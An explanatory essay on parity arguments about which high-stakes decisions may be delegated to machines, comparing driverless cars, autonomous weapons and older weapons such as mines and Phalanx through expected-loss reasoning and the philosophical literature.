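# Parity arguments about which high-stakes decisions may be delegated to machines

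## What is a parity argument about delegation, and how can it be tested?

A parity argument about delegation is an argument that if it is acceptable to let a machine make one kind of decision, it must be acceptable to let a machine make another, because there is no morally relevant difference between them. Philosophers, lawyers and campaigners make such arguments about weapons, medicine, courts and credit, some to widen what machines may decide and others to narrow it. The disputed decisions are high-stakes ones, where a mistake can kill someone or take away their freedom or their home.

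San Francisco appears to accept driverless taxis but reject armed police robots. A critic could point out that both machines can kill, and ask what the difference is. In December 2022, the city's Board of Supervisors voted to bar police from using robots for deadly force, a week after approving the idea, according to Fortune's *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots patrol* (2022). Waymo's driverless taxis, meanwhile, have kept spreading. *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the company received final permission to serve the rest of the region.

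The critic's argument is weaker than it first appears. Two state agencies gave that permission, not the city, so no single body holds both views. More importantly, the police robots were remote-controlled, as KQED noted, so an officer would have chosen when to set off the explosive. The plan may have been wrong for other reasons, but it did not delegate a decision to a machine, so a taxi that brakes on its own is a poor comparison.

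### Delegation, and where the human stands

Delegation here means letting a machine's output settle a decision, so that no human judges the individual case before the decision takes effect. Some definitions, such as the one in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), also include a transfer of responsibility and accountability. The simpler definition is more useful for parity arguments, because people disagree about whether anyone remains responsible after a decision is delegated.

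Military writers usually describe the human's role in relation to a "loop", the cycle from information to action. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) gives the standard definitions. With a human in the loop, a weapon selects targets and fires only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself under an operator who can override it. With the human out of the loop, it acts without any human input. Out-of-the-loop operation is plainly delegation, while in-the-loop operation is not, provided the human really judges each case. Whether on-the-loop operation is delegation depends on the supervisor. If the action goes ahead before anyone has looked at it, the machine's output has settled the matter, even though the operator formally has a veto. Human Rights Watch takes a similar view and counts weapons under very limited supervision as effectively out of the loop.

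The labels are still ambiguous. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a US Army lawyer's case for dropping them, uses the example of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but only on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the next vehicle, even though the driver does the same things in both cases. DiNapoli also objects that the labels set no minimum quality for the human's involvement. Both objections are fair, but they lose much of their force when we specify the decision, because "Who judged whether to brake just then?" has an answer, while "Is there a human in the loop?" often does not.

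Advice can become delegation even if no one says so. The clearest legal example is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the EU's highest court, the CJEU. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had noted that the score normally determined whether the client would deal with the person at all, and that the client could not explain the score because it had never received the details. The EU court held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. As Verfassungsblog (2023) observes, that conclusion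 relies on the referring court's description of how lenders behave. The case would be different for a lender that used the score as one consideration among several.

People who sign off on machine output often drift into approving it without checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked AI suggestions on a labelling task. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra effort. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) connects this with Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automation leaves humans with monitoring, the job they do worst. Economists similarly distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI systems that draw up the options, where managers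 may keep formal authority but lose real authority.

A low rate of overruling does not prove that this has happened, since a careful reviewer would also agree with a very good machine nearly every time. The test is whether the reviewer examines the case with enough time and information to reach a different answer.

### The argument and its reverse

With delegation defined, the argument has three steps.

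1. It is permissible to delegate decision A.
2. A and B do not differ in any way relevant to delegation.
3. So it is permissible to delegate decision B.

The argument is valid, and so is its reverse, which keeps the second step but starts from the claim that delegating B is wrong and concludes that delegating A is wrong too. In *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Dombrovszki (2021) presents both directions for weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The paper concludes that, unless someone finds a relevant distinction, we should either welcome these weapons along with other potentially lethal AI or rule out all of it. Some opponents of autonomous weapons accept the second option. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, quoted by Dombrovszki, write that they are "not ultimately concerned" if their objection also rules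 out driverless cars.

Consistency alone does not determine whether to accept delegating B or reject delegating A. It shows only that three beliefs cannot all be true: that delegating A is fine, that delegating B is wrong, and that there is no relevant difference between them. The probabilities a coherent person assigns to three such claims add up to at most 2, so someone who starts out 90% sure of each, for a total of 2.7, must lower the total by at least 0.7. A person with long experience of A and only a vague unease about B will probably give up the unease. Someone who is certain that delegating B is wrong, and had accepted delegating A without much thought, has reason to reject delegating A instead. Anyone can also reject the claim that there is no relevant difference by identifying an asymmetry, a difference between A and B that justifies treating their delegation differently. Most of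 the substantive work in this literature goes into identifying such asymmetries.

The steps above set out cross-domain parity, which compares two kinds of decision, such as targeting in war and crash avoidance on the road. Human-machine parity compares a human and a machine making the same decision. Those who argue from it typically object that people demand something of the machine that they have never demanded of the human, such as a full explanation of a diagnosis. The two kinds of argument often appear in the same paragraph, but they need different replies. A fact about battlefields may defeat a comparison with roads, but it does not show that a machine on the battlefield should meet a stricter standard than a soldier.

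### Comparing the human with the machine

To test which differences between A and B are relevant to delegation, let H be how morally bad a decision is expected to be when a human makes it, and M the same when a machine makes it. Each includes possible errors, weighted by likelihood and severity, and any wrong in the process itself, such as treating someone disrespectfully while reaching the correct answer. A difference is relevant only if it changes how M compares with H. Under this test, human-machine parity requires us to count in H whatever we count in M. Cross-domain parity is the claim that if M is below H for one decision, it is below H for the other.

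The asymmetry most often proposed is that B is more serious than A. Suppose the human errs in 2% of cases and the machine in 1%, and let the stakes be the moral loss from one error. The table gives the expected loss per decision. Its last two columns add a wrong in the process that occurs only when the machine decides, fixed at 5 units in one column and equal to 2% of the stakes in the other.

| Stakes | H | M, errors only | M, plus a fixed wrong of 5 | M, plus a wrong of 2% of the stakes |
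|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 100 | 105 | 300 |

Where only errors count, raising the stakes a hundredfold multiplies the harm from each decider's errors by a hundred, so the machine's advantage grows from 1 unit to 100. A fixed wrong in the process outweighs the machine's advantage when the stakes are low, but no longer does once they pass 500. Taken alone, then, the fact that a decision is a matter of life and death is a reason to use whichever decider errs less. An opponent who objects to the machine because the stakes are high has to claim that the wrong of being judged by a machine grows with the stakes, as in the last column. That may well be true of killing or imprisonment, but the objection is then about the process and needs its own defence. If the machine errs more than the human, higher stakes count against it for the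 same arithmetical reason.

According to a rival intuition, a machine should need more certainty before it acts when more is at stake. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) turns this into a rule for AI agents. An agent may act alone only if the probability that the action is authorised clears a threshold, which never falls as severity rises. Otherwise it must ask or hold back. This rule is compatible with the table. Suppose the time and trouble of asking a human counts as a loss of 1 unit, and the human still errs 2% of the time. At stakes of 10 units, acting alone is the better choice once the machine is 88% likely to be right. At stakes of 1,000, the figure is 97.9%. It keeps rising with the stakes but never exceeds 98%, the human's own reliability. If the threshold rose above 98%, some of the highest-stakes decisions would go to the human even when the machine was more likely to be right.

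*Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) reports a survey of ordinary opinion, with about 1,000 responses on 100 tasks ranging from cleaning a house to medical diagnosis. Willingness to delegate correlated with trust in the machine but had no significant correlation with risk, which fits the table. No task drew an average preference for full automation, which suggests that people either doubted the machines of 2019 on every task or saw a drawback in delegating that had little to do with error. The survey is not enough to distinguish these explanations, because it collected only about ten responses per task, five for each of two versions of the questionnaire, all from paid online workers in the United States.

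The test leaves out the constraints that some moral views include, which are rules against certain acts however much good the act would do. If letting a machine decide to kill a person breaks such a rule, no advantage in accuracy makes up for it. It is better to check for violations before making the comparison than to count them in M as infinitely bad, because then even the smallest chance of a violation would outweigh everything else and rule out nearly any use of machines.

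The other omission is uncertainty about M, which is only an average. Compare a machine known to err in 1% of cases with a new one that, as far as anyone can tell, is equally likely to err never or in 2% of cases. Their expected costs are identical. But over 10,000 decisions, the known machine will make about 100 mistakes, while the new one will make either none or about 200, quite possibly repeating the same mistake. A regulator could therefore license the known machine and hold back the new one without being inconsistent.

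A pro tanto reason always counts for or against an act, but other reasons can outweigh it. Suppose that delegation creates a responsibility gap, a case in which a machine does wrong and no human can fairly take the blame, and that this adds 5 units to M wherever it occurs. In decision A, the human's expected cost is 20 and the machine's errors add 10 to M, so M is 15 and delegation is better. In decision B, the human's expected cost is again 20 but the machine's errors add 18, so M is 23 and delegation is worse. The objection applies equally to both decisions but defeats delegation only in B. So an author who shows that every objection to delegating B also applies to A has not yet shown that the two deserve the same verdict, because the benefits have to match as well. Dombrovszki comes close to conceding this when discussing malfunction and hacking, where the "more important question" turns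 out to be the trade-off between risks and benefits. From there on, the case depends on how large the benefits of each technology are, which is an empirical matter.

### Why trust in one task need not extend to all

Parity arguments often rely on a general impression that a machine has earned our trust. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows how little that impression can support. The paper models a principal, who may keep a decision or hand it over, and an agent, whose beliefs and values may differ from hers. Hardly any real adviser meets the paper's conditions for universal delegation, which means being willing to hand over any decision. Even when the two share the same values, the principal must have what the paper calls total trust: whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least t, she must expect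 it to be at least t as well. When their values may differ, she must also come to rank the available acts as the agent does, once she knows what the agent believes and wants.

Delegating one type of decision requires much less. In the paper's example, the principal will face a bet on rain at an unknown price x. The bet pays 1 − x if it rains and loses x if it does not. She puts the chance of rain at 0.5, and the agent will put it at either 0.6 or 0.4. She thinks the agent is far too timid, and that rain is certain if its estimate is 0.6 and impossible if its estimate is 0.4. She should delegate this bet whatever the price, because the agent's choices will never do worse than her own and will sometimes do better. She can still disagree with the agent about particular bets. At a price of 0.9, an agent with an estimate of 0.6 will decline a bet that she would consider a sure win if she knew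 that estimate.

A slight change to the bet reverses the verdict. If the price is fixed at 0.9 and the bet lapses whenever the agent's figure is 0.4, she expects to win 0.1 half the time and lose nothing otherwise, but the agent would turn the bet down. She should therefore make this decision herself, even though the agent and its knowledge of the weather are the same as before.

Values can have the same effect as beliefs. In another of the paper's examples Alice may open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. Opening it is worth 2 to her on average. Bob knows more, since he has seen one value that the box does not contain. If he wanted exactly what Alice wants, his choices would earn her about 2.33. But Bob's own payoff is hers plus 4 or minus 3, with even odds, and this distorts his choices enough that she ends up with about 1.92. She does slightly better by deciding for herself,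 although he is the better informed of the two. (The paper's own score for Bob leaves out two of the gains listed in its appendix, which affects the margin but not the verdict.)

For a single context, Herrmann and colleagues propose a rule close to the comparison of H and M. Under this rule, the principal delegates when the agent's expected loss from wrong choices is no greater than her own. Loss is measured by what the principal values, so a wrong done to a third party counts only if she cares about it. The rule also includes a complication that the simple comparison misses, which they call reach. A machine may face different decisions from the ones a human would have faced, because it has options the human lacks or creates situations the human never would. Comparing the average loss per decision is then no longer fair, and one has to compare the losses across all the decisions each would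 face.

*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that on 11 November 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways, after its cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, but left the rest of its permit in place. The regulator thus treated freeway driving differently from other driving, though the two look far more alike than driving and warfare. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, adds that Waymo then took its cars off freeways in every market where it had used them. The company and its regulator learned that M was higher on the freeway by letting the cars drive there, and Waymo says the construction-site incident on Highway 101 caused no injuries or collisions. Herrmann and colleagues point out that this kind of learning becomes less available as the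 stakes rise. An army or a court may have to estimate M for a new task before the first case, and that estimate deserves less confidence than a record of miles driven.

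## If driverless cars are acceptable, are autonomous weapons?

Dombrovszki takes the usual objections to autonomous weapons one at a time and argues that nearly all of them also count against driverless cars.

The objection that autonomous weapons could malfunction or be hacked is the easiest to match with civilian technology. Cars, diagnostic systems and networked cities can also fail or be hacked, and few people want to halt work on those. Dombrovszki suggests that weapons are the safer case because they would operate only in militarised zones, where a failure would harm combatants, whereas a faulty car could hit a crowd. This is the weakest step in the paper, because armies often fight in cities, and the law of war protects soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Enemies also have the money and motive to hack a weapon. The objection is therefore stronger against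 weapons than against cars.

Human Rights Watch argued that machines would be unable to tell combatants from civilians or to judge whether an attack is proportionate. Dombrovszki replies that city driving is no easier. A car has to read a police officer's hand signals, allow for drivers who break the rules, get through roadworks and decide whether to exceed the speed limit by 10%. He concedes in a footnote that camouflage and mimicry are common in battle, but claims that everyone in battle wants combatants and civilians to be clearly distinguishable. Guerrillas who fight without uniforms, whom he mentions himself, do not want that. No pedestrian uses a disguise to fool a car, and an enemy who finds one that works on a machine can use it against every copy of that machine.

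The proportionality requirement is harder for machines to meet than Dombrovszki allows. He treats it as using no more force than the objective requires, a calculation machines should do well. The legal rule instead forbids attacks in which the foreseeable harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. A machine might estimate both quantities, but there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other, so there is no set of correct answers to train it on. Human commanders have no agreed method either, so this counts against the machine only if their judgement is better.

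Dombrovszki objects that writers on autonomous weapons treat the responsibility gap as grounds for a ban, while writers on driverless cars treat it as a problem to solve, even though nobody has settled who should answer for a fatal crash.

Some fear that autonomous weapons would make wars easier to start, because a country that risks fewer of its own soldiers and expects to win may go to war more readily. Driverless cars raise no obvious equivalent concern, so Dombrovszki compares autonomous weapons with earlier military technology instead. Cannon in the 15th century, steel and steam in the 19th and nuclear weapons in the 20th also gave some countries a sudden advantage. Borrowing from Strawser's earlier defence of drones, he concludes that anyone who rejects autonomous weapons for making war easier to start should reject all new military technology, including defensive systems, unless it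 is medical.

That does not follow, because the objection is a reason that other reasons can outweigh. It may rule out only the weapons that do the most to make war easier, or that do the least good in return. It also concerns the number of decisions, a complication Herrmann and colleagues call reach. A weapon that halves the wrongful deaths per attack causes more of them overall if it triples the number of attacks.

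### The evidence on cars and on weapons

Dombrovszki admitted in 2021 that his claims about the difficulty of the two tasks were speculation, and that whether either machine reduces harm could be learned only from experience. There is now a good deal of experience with driverless cars, most of it Waymo's. The table gives five comparisons with human drivers.

| Driverless miles | What the comparison counts | Reduction |
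|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | Crashes reported to police; crashes with any reported injury | 55%; 80% |
| 25.3 million | Insurance claims for property damage; for bodily injury | 88%; 92% |
| About 50 million | Crashes per million miles (1.28 against 4.06) | 68% |
| 56.7 million | Crashes at intersections; with pedestrians; with cyclists and motorcyclists | 96%; 92%; 82% |
| 271 million | Crashes with any injury; with a serious injury or worse | 82%; 95% |

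The last row is Waymo's own analysis of five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse and 841 fewer with any injury, regardless of fault. These figures imply about 3 serious crashes where average drivers would have had about 58, and about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,025. The 50-million-mile study is independent of Waymo and comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, as TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the 7.1-million-mile study by Kusano and colleagues and its 56.7-million-mile successor. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the successor's percentages by type of crash.

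*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the reductions in the insurance comparison were still 86% and 90% when the human drivers had recent cars with modern driver-assistance systems. This suggests that driverless cars don't do well simply because they are new.

Data on crashes involving human drivers are easy to get, but data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through, as Hughes (2026) points out in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*. The rows count different things, so the rise from 55% to 95% does not measure progress. They also describe one company in places it chose, and averages can hide weak spots. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin, and the California freeway ban followed trouble in construction zones, which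 Dombrovszki had listed as hard for a car. The average human driver is also a lenient benchmark, because the average includes people who are drunk or half asleep.

Deaths are the hardest outcome to assess. The recent US road death rate is a little over one per 100 million miles, so average driving over 271 million miles would produce about three deaths. Even a fleet no safer than average would have no deaths over that distance about one time in twenty. These limits mostly affect estimates of how large the safety gain is. It is hard to doubt that there is some gain on the streets where the cars operate.

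Dombrovszki's comparison has nothing of this kind for weapons, and the case for autonomous weapons has relied heavily on evidence about people. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who believes that robots could behave better than soldiers, draws mainly on a US Army medical study from the Iraq War, according to *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*. In that study, troops admitted to war crimes, described others that nobody had reported, and often did not know what counts as a war crime. This is evidence about H, the moral cost of leaving the decision to humans. It suggests that a machine would not have to behave very well to improve on soldiers, but it does not show whether a machine would do so.

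To produce evidence comparable to the driving record, an army would have to count every occasion on which the weapon could have fired, including those when it correctly did not. It would also need independent findings about who was killed, and figures for human soldiers in similar fighting. Armies have reasons to keep such data secret, and the data would quickly become outdated once the enemy changed tactics.

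Part of the case for these weapons rests on protecting soldiers rather than on accuracy. Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) cites Strawser's defense of remotely piloted drones, which relies on a "Principle of Unnecessary Risk" that an army should not expose its own people to danger for no good purpose. But distance already protects a drone pilot in a remote control room, so the principle supports delegation only where the remote link may fail or the enemy can reach the operator.

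### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argued in 2015 for an objection to autonomous weapons that would hold even if the weapons performed perfectly. They claim that anyone who decides a matter of life and death must act for the right reasons. Under just war theory, the main tradition of thought about when and how to fight, leaders who take a country to war must already meet this requirement, and the philosophers extend it to every soldier. They think a machine cannot meet it, because acting for a reason requires something like beliefs and desires, or at least the capacity to see a fact as a reason.

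Their main example, which Dombrovszki quotes at length, is a sociopathic soldier. He takes no pleasure in hurting people, but he never treats the harm an act would do to someone as a reason against it. His country is defending itself against an invasion, and he joins the army, perhaps because he loves following orders. He kills scores of enemy soldiers while obeying every rule about civilians and proportionate force. They argue that if there is something wrong with sending him, there is something equally wrong with sending a machine. They accept that armies already contain a few such men, but reply that failing to screen them all out is different from a policy of deploying them in large numbers. They also call the objection pro tanto, so a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh it.

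The example is effective, though some of the unease may come from a suspicion that such a man would do something terrible if his orders changed. The example excludes that possibility by stipulation, but a stipulation does not always change people's intuitions. A more direct problem is that real soldiers also kill out of hatred, revenge or boredom. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, a later paper by Skerker and two of the original three authors, Purves and Jenkins, concedes that the objection "cuts both ways", because a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill* (2022) goes further and prefers such a machine to ordinary troops, who will probably act for the right reasons but may not. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* (Simpson, 2024) rejects the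 original argument as unsound.

Even if the objection to autonomous weapons works, it seems to apply to driverless cars too, since a car that must strike one of two people has no reasons for its choice. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser reply that people build cars to make travel safer, not to kill, and that a car will rarely face lethal choices, while a weapon will make them all the time. They do not insist on either reply. They write that any machine that makes morally serious decisions should have to meet a high standard, and that perhaps no autonomous system could.

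Dombrovszki answers the point about frequency by arguing that only accidental killings of civilians should count, since enemy combatants are legitimate targets. Counted this way, he argues, weapons are only slightly worse than cars. But this assumes what is in dispute, because the sociopathic soldier is meant to trouble us even though he kills only legitimate targets. If a machine's lack of reasons makes a killing wrong, then every lethal attack should count, including those on combatants.

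Dombrovszki also complains that his opponents never specify how many lethal decisions are too many, but their argument does not need a threshold. Suppose that leaving one lethal choice to a machine is as bad as half a death. A fleet of cars that prevents 50 deaths and makes one such choice then has a net benefit equivalent to 49.5 deaths prevented, while a weapon that prevents 50 wrongful deaths over 1,000 lethal attacks has a net harm equivalent to 450 deaths. Cars prevent most deaths by monitoring the road and braking early, when nobody has to choose a victim, but a weapon can prevent wrongful deaths only by making the kind of decision that the opponents object to. The frequency of lethal decisions is therefore relevant to who should make them. How much it matters depends on how bad each delegated choice is, which nobody knows how to measure. The weapon in this example would break even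 if each choice were as bad as a twentieth of a death.

It is also easy to exaggerate how rarely driverless cars will face lethal choices. Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, imagine a type of collision that each car has a 0.01% chance of ever facing. If a company sells 100,000 cars, the chance that none of them will face it is about 0.0045%. At least one car will almost certainly have to make the choice, so the objection also counts against cars, though far less heavily.

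### Killing as an aim, and liability to harm

The different purposes of the two machines probably explain much of why people feel differently about them. Dombrovszki replies that a country fighting a just war has a right to use weapons, that no choice of weapon could make an unjust war legitimate, and that the ultimate purpose of autonomous weapons would be to protect innocent people and bring peace sooner.

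A familiar distinction in ethics strengthens the point. Many philosophers hold that killing someone as an aim, or as a means to an aim, is harder to justify than causing a death that one foresees but does not seek. On this view, a pilot who bombs civilians to spread terror does something worse than one who destroys an arms factory and kills the same number of civilians nearby. Deaths caused by driverless cars are side effects of transport, whereas an autonomous weapon that kills its target does what its makers intended.

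But a rifleman also aims to kill. The distinction between intended deaths and side effects makes an attack graver than a road accident, whoever is responsible, so it raises H as well as M, the moral cost of leaving the decision to the machine. It counts against delegation only with a further premise, such as that intended killing requires someone who understands what they are doing and why. That premise is a narrower form of the right-reasons objection, one that might not apply to cars. But it is hard to defend, because we also expect the pilot bombing the arms factory to take the nearby deaths seriously, although they are side effects.

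Dombrovszki argues that in an army the commander bears the responsibility, so it may be enough if the commander acts for the right reasons. He adds that armies want a machine without moral sense because it will follow orders precisely, which makes its likeness to the sociopath "not a bug, but a feature". The argument is convincing when a commander sends a weapon to sink a particular warship. It is less convincing when the commander supplies only a description and the machine finds the people who fit it, because the commander then has a reason for attacking people of that kind but has never considered whether to kill the particular person the machine finds.

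Someone is liable to harm if they have lost the right not to be harmed, for example by posing an unjust threat. At first, liability seems to make autonomous weapons easier to justify than driverless cars. If an invading soldier is liable to attack, killing him in defence need not wrong him. Pedestrians have done nothing to lose their right not to be harmed, so when both machines work as intended, the pedestrians a car occasionally kills have a stronger complaint than the soldiers a weapon kills.

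However, liability also means that a weapon must sort people into those it may attack and those it may not. A car does not have this task because it should avoid everyone, whether or not they have forfeited any rights. A machine may well do the sorting better or worse than a human, so this difference is relevant to delegation, unlike the bare distinction between aims and side effects.

How hard the sorting is depends on what makes a person liable to attack. On the traditional view, which Skerker and colleagues take as their starting point, soldiers on both sides may attack each other, whichever side is in the right. A machine would then mainly have to recognise fighters and notice when they surrender. Critics of that view hold that soldiers fighting for a just cause have not lost their rights. No sensor can detect whether a cause is just, and a young conscript can rarely judge this, so the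 critics' view adds errors to both H and M.

### Different rules for machines

The argument so far assumes that the same moral principles apply to cars, weapons and people, which the philosopher Linda Eggert disputed in 2023. On a common view, humans are bound by the same principles about harming others at home, at the wheel and in battle. But a driver may give some priority to her own life, whereas a car perhaps must not favour its passengers, since the state that regulates it must value all citizens' lives equally. A soldier who kills an innocent person under duress or on bad information may have an excuse, but a weapon cannot, so Eggert concludes that weapons must follow stricter rules than soldiers. The principles for cars and weapons also differ, because a car should minimise overall harm, while a weapon should attack only people who are morally liable to be attacked.

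If Eggert is right, we cannot infer what a weapon may do from what a car may do. That would rule out some careless parity arguments, but it would not settle whether to delegate, because people can agree on the right rules for a weapon and still disagree about whether a machine or a soldier should apply them. The rules for cars and weapons may also differ less than they seem to. Both machines could follow a single principle, which is to harm nobody who is not liable and, where that is impossible, to harm as few such people as they can. On an ordinary street nobody is liable, so the principle reduces to minimising harm.

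The argument about excuses matters more for human-machine parity. An excuse removes blame but does not make the killing permissible. The soldier was never allowed to kill the innocent person, so forbidding the weapon from doing so is not a double standard. For the same reason, excused killings belong in H, and leaving them out because nobody was to blame would make the human record look better than it is.

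Eggert would hold a weapon to stricter rules than a soldier, but Francis and Karhu argue that machines may sometimes have looser rules than humans. They reject the idea that we may program a machine to do something only if an impartial human would be permitted to do it in the same situation. In one of their cases, three unconscious patients, Ali, Bianca and Annabelle, have a disease that will take one of three equally likely forms. Each form spares a different patient and kills the other two. A drug would save those two but kill the one the disease would have spared.

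Once a doctor knows that Ali is the patient who would live without the drug, giving it means killing him to save two others, which most people think is wrong. But if someone must irreversibly program a robot before anyone knows which form the disease will take, programming it to give the drug cuts each patient's risk of death from two in three to one in three. Francis and Karhu conclude that programming it this way is permissible, even though the robot will later give the drug in a situation where the doctor may not.

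A critic could object that the programmer already knows the drug will kill somebody who would have lived, and that not knowing who is no excuse. Francis and Karhu answer by imagining a separate drug for each patient. Giving Ali his drug halves his risk and affects nobody else, so it is permissible, and the same holds for Bianca and Annabelle. Giving all three drugs amounts to giving the original one, so that is permissible too. The philosopher Johann Frick would still object, because he holds that every stage of a procedure, including those a machine carries out, must be justifiable to each person at the time. Francis and Karhu reply that only human decisions can be justified or unjustified, so the question of justification arises when people program and deploy the machine, not when it acts. They see a difficulty if humans can step in later, since the programmer would foresee having to override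 the robot. One of their solutions is to limit the claim to machines that nobody can override, but most people would not want to trust such machines.

Given this result, human-machine parity requires comparing the programmer with a hospital that sets a policy in advance, not with a doctor who already knows the victim's name. The hospital would still need a doctor willing to carry out the policy, whereas with the robot, no person has to carry it out.

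The argument from expected benefit supports driverless cars more strongly than autonomous weapons. As long as nobody knows who will be in the next crash, most people on the streets can expect to gain from cars that minimize injuries, whether or not they agreed to share the road with such cars. Civilians near a battle can also expect to gain from a weapon that hits fewer of them than soldiers would. Enemy soldiers cannot expect to gain from a weapon designed to find them, so any justification for targeting them must rest on their liability to attack.

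Francis and Karhu have another argument that fits weapons better. Suppose police announce that their robots will answer any kidnapping with overwhelming force, killing kidnappers and hostages alike. If the threat deters every kidnapper, programming the robots this way may be permissible, although no officer could permissibly give that order during a real kidnapping. They make the same point about a machine that would destroy the world after a nuclear attack, provided that rival states are certain to behave rationally and nothing can go wrong. No army can count on either condition, and after a false alarm the machine would carry out an attack that no human could justify ordering.

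## Do weapons already in use settle the matter?

Armies and navies have long used weapons that fire without a person choosing the particular target. Supporters of autonomous weapons can therefore argue that we already accept mines, homing missiles and automatic ship defences, and that autonomous weapons are only more sophisticated. This comparison is closer than the one with cars, because all of these machines exist to destroy things in war. But the older weapons leave very different decisions to the machine, and most countries have banned anti-personnel mines.

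### What people decide before the weapon fires

A pressure mine, the simplest case, explodes when enough weight presses on its plate. The soldiers who lay it choose where it goes and, by choosing the model, roughly how much weight sets it off. An anti-vehicle mine usually needs well over 100 kilograms, so a person can often walk across it, but a child can set off an anti-personnel mine as readily as a soldier can. Nobody chooses when the mine explodes, and it may still work decades after the war.

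A homing missile steers itself towards heat, a radar echo or a radio signal. If a pilot locks it onto one aircraft before launch, a human has judged the individual case and the missile only follows the target, so it is not a precedent for delegation. Other weapons find their target after launch. Israel's Harpy, a drone with a warhead, circles over an area and dives at enemy radars that switch on. Its users choose the area and the kind of radar, but the radar it hits may not have been transmitting when they launched the drone.

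Phalanx, which the US Navy introduced in 1980, is a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles after they have got past a ship's other defences. Its computer checks the speed and course of approaching objects, and in automatic mode the gun fires at those that seem to threaten the ship. The crew decides when to turn that mode on and off.

| Weapon | What people fix beforehand | What they leave to the weapon |
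|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | Place and trigger weight | Who sets it off, and when |
| Missile locked on before launch | The individual target | Steering |
| Harpy | Area, period and type of radar | Which radar, and when |
| Phalanx | The ship to protect, the period in automatic mode, and what speeds and courses count as a threat | Which object to shoot, and when |
| Autonomous weapon that hunts soldiers | Area, period and a description of the target | Who fits the description, which of them to attack, and when |

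Under the usual definition, every weapon in the table except the locked-on missile already counts as autonomous. Anyone who rejects all autonomous weapons must therefore also reject Phalanx, which few people want to do, so most opponents need a narrower objection.

### Three proposed differences

In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, the political philosopher Leveringhaus (2022) finds little that is morally new in autonomous weapons. One objection to these weapons is that it is degrading for a machine to pick one enemy soldier over another for no discoverable reason. Leveringhaus answers that a mortar crew firing at an enemy position doesn't know which soldier will die either. Often the only explanation for why a particular soldier died is that he was a combatant in the wrong place.

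However, the mortar crew has already judged that there are enemy soldiers at that position, and chance then determines which of them are hit. The autonomous weapon also has to judge who is an enemy soldier. Leveringhaus assumes for the sake of argument that it can, but doubts that any machine will ever be able to.

Leveringhaus does find one loss. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire, out of pity or mercy, even when they would be allowed to kill, but an autonomous weapon attacks once it has picked its target. The NATO pilots who bombed Serbia from 15,000 feet never saw the people below, but each still had to decide to release the bombs. Leveringhaus thinks saving enough lives could outweigh this loss. The loss also explains why Phalanx troubles so few people, since it is a ship's gun that fires at missiles, and mercy doesn't apply to them.

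That suggests the line should run between weapons that target objects and weapons that target people. But a tank has a crew and a radar station has operators, and if killing them is acceptable, the fact that someone dies cannot by itself rule out a weapon aimed at infantry. The better reason for the distinction is that a tank is much easier to recognise, whoever is inside, while a man with a rifle may be a soldier, a farmer or someone trying to surrender. The distinction therefore affects how a machine compares with a human, though this reason for it would disappear if a machine could recognise soldiers reliably.

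Defence and attack differ mainly in how much time people have to decide. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers its last 1.5 kilometres in five seconds, which is too little time for a sailor to study the radar and choose a response. In 1987, two Iraqi missiles hit the American frigate Stark, whose Phalanx gun was not in automatic mode, and killed 37 sailors. But the gun can also cause harm. During an exercise in 1996, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down the American plane towing its practice target, after an officer gave clearance to fire too early. Both crew members survived.

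These cases support delegation where a human couldn't act in time. They don't support it for a drone that searches a town for an hour, because an operator could look at each target first. Calling a weapon defensive doesn't settle whether delegation is justified, since an army defending its own territory may have hours to choose its targets. A harder problem is that automation can create the shortage of time that then justifies more automation. If one side's drones attack within seconds of finding a target, the other side has to respond as quickly.

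The last difference is between **a fixed trigger and a learned classification**. Engineers can write down what sets off a mine or which speeds and courses Phalanx treats as threatening, but a system that has learned from examples to recognise soldiers follows no such list. Leveringhaus regards this unpredictability as the main problem with autonomous weapons. He asks how anyone could be sure that a robot would not learn to treat children as threats after one child threw a rock at it.

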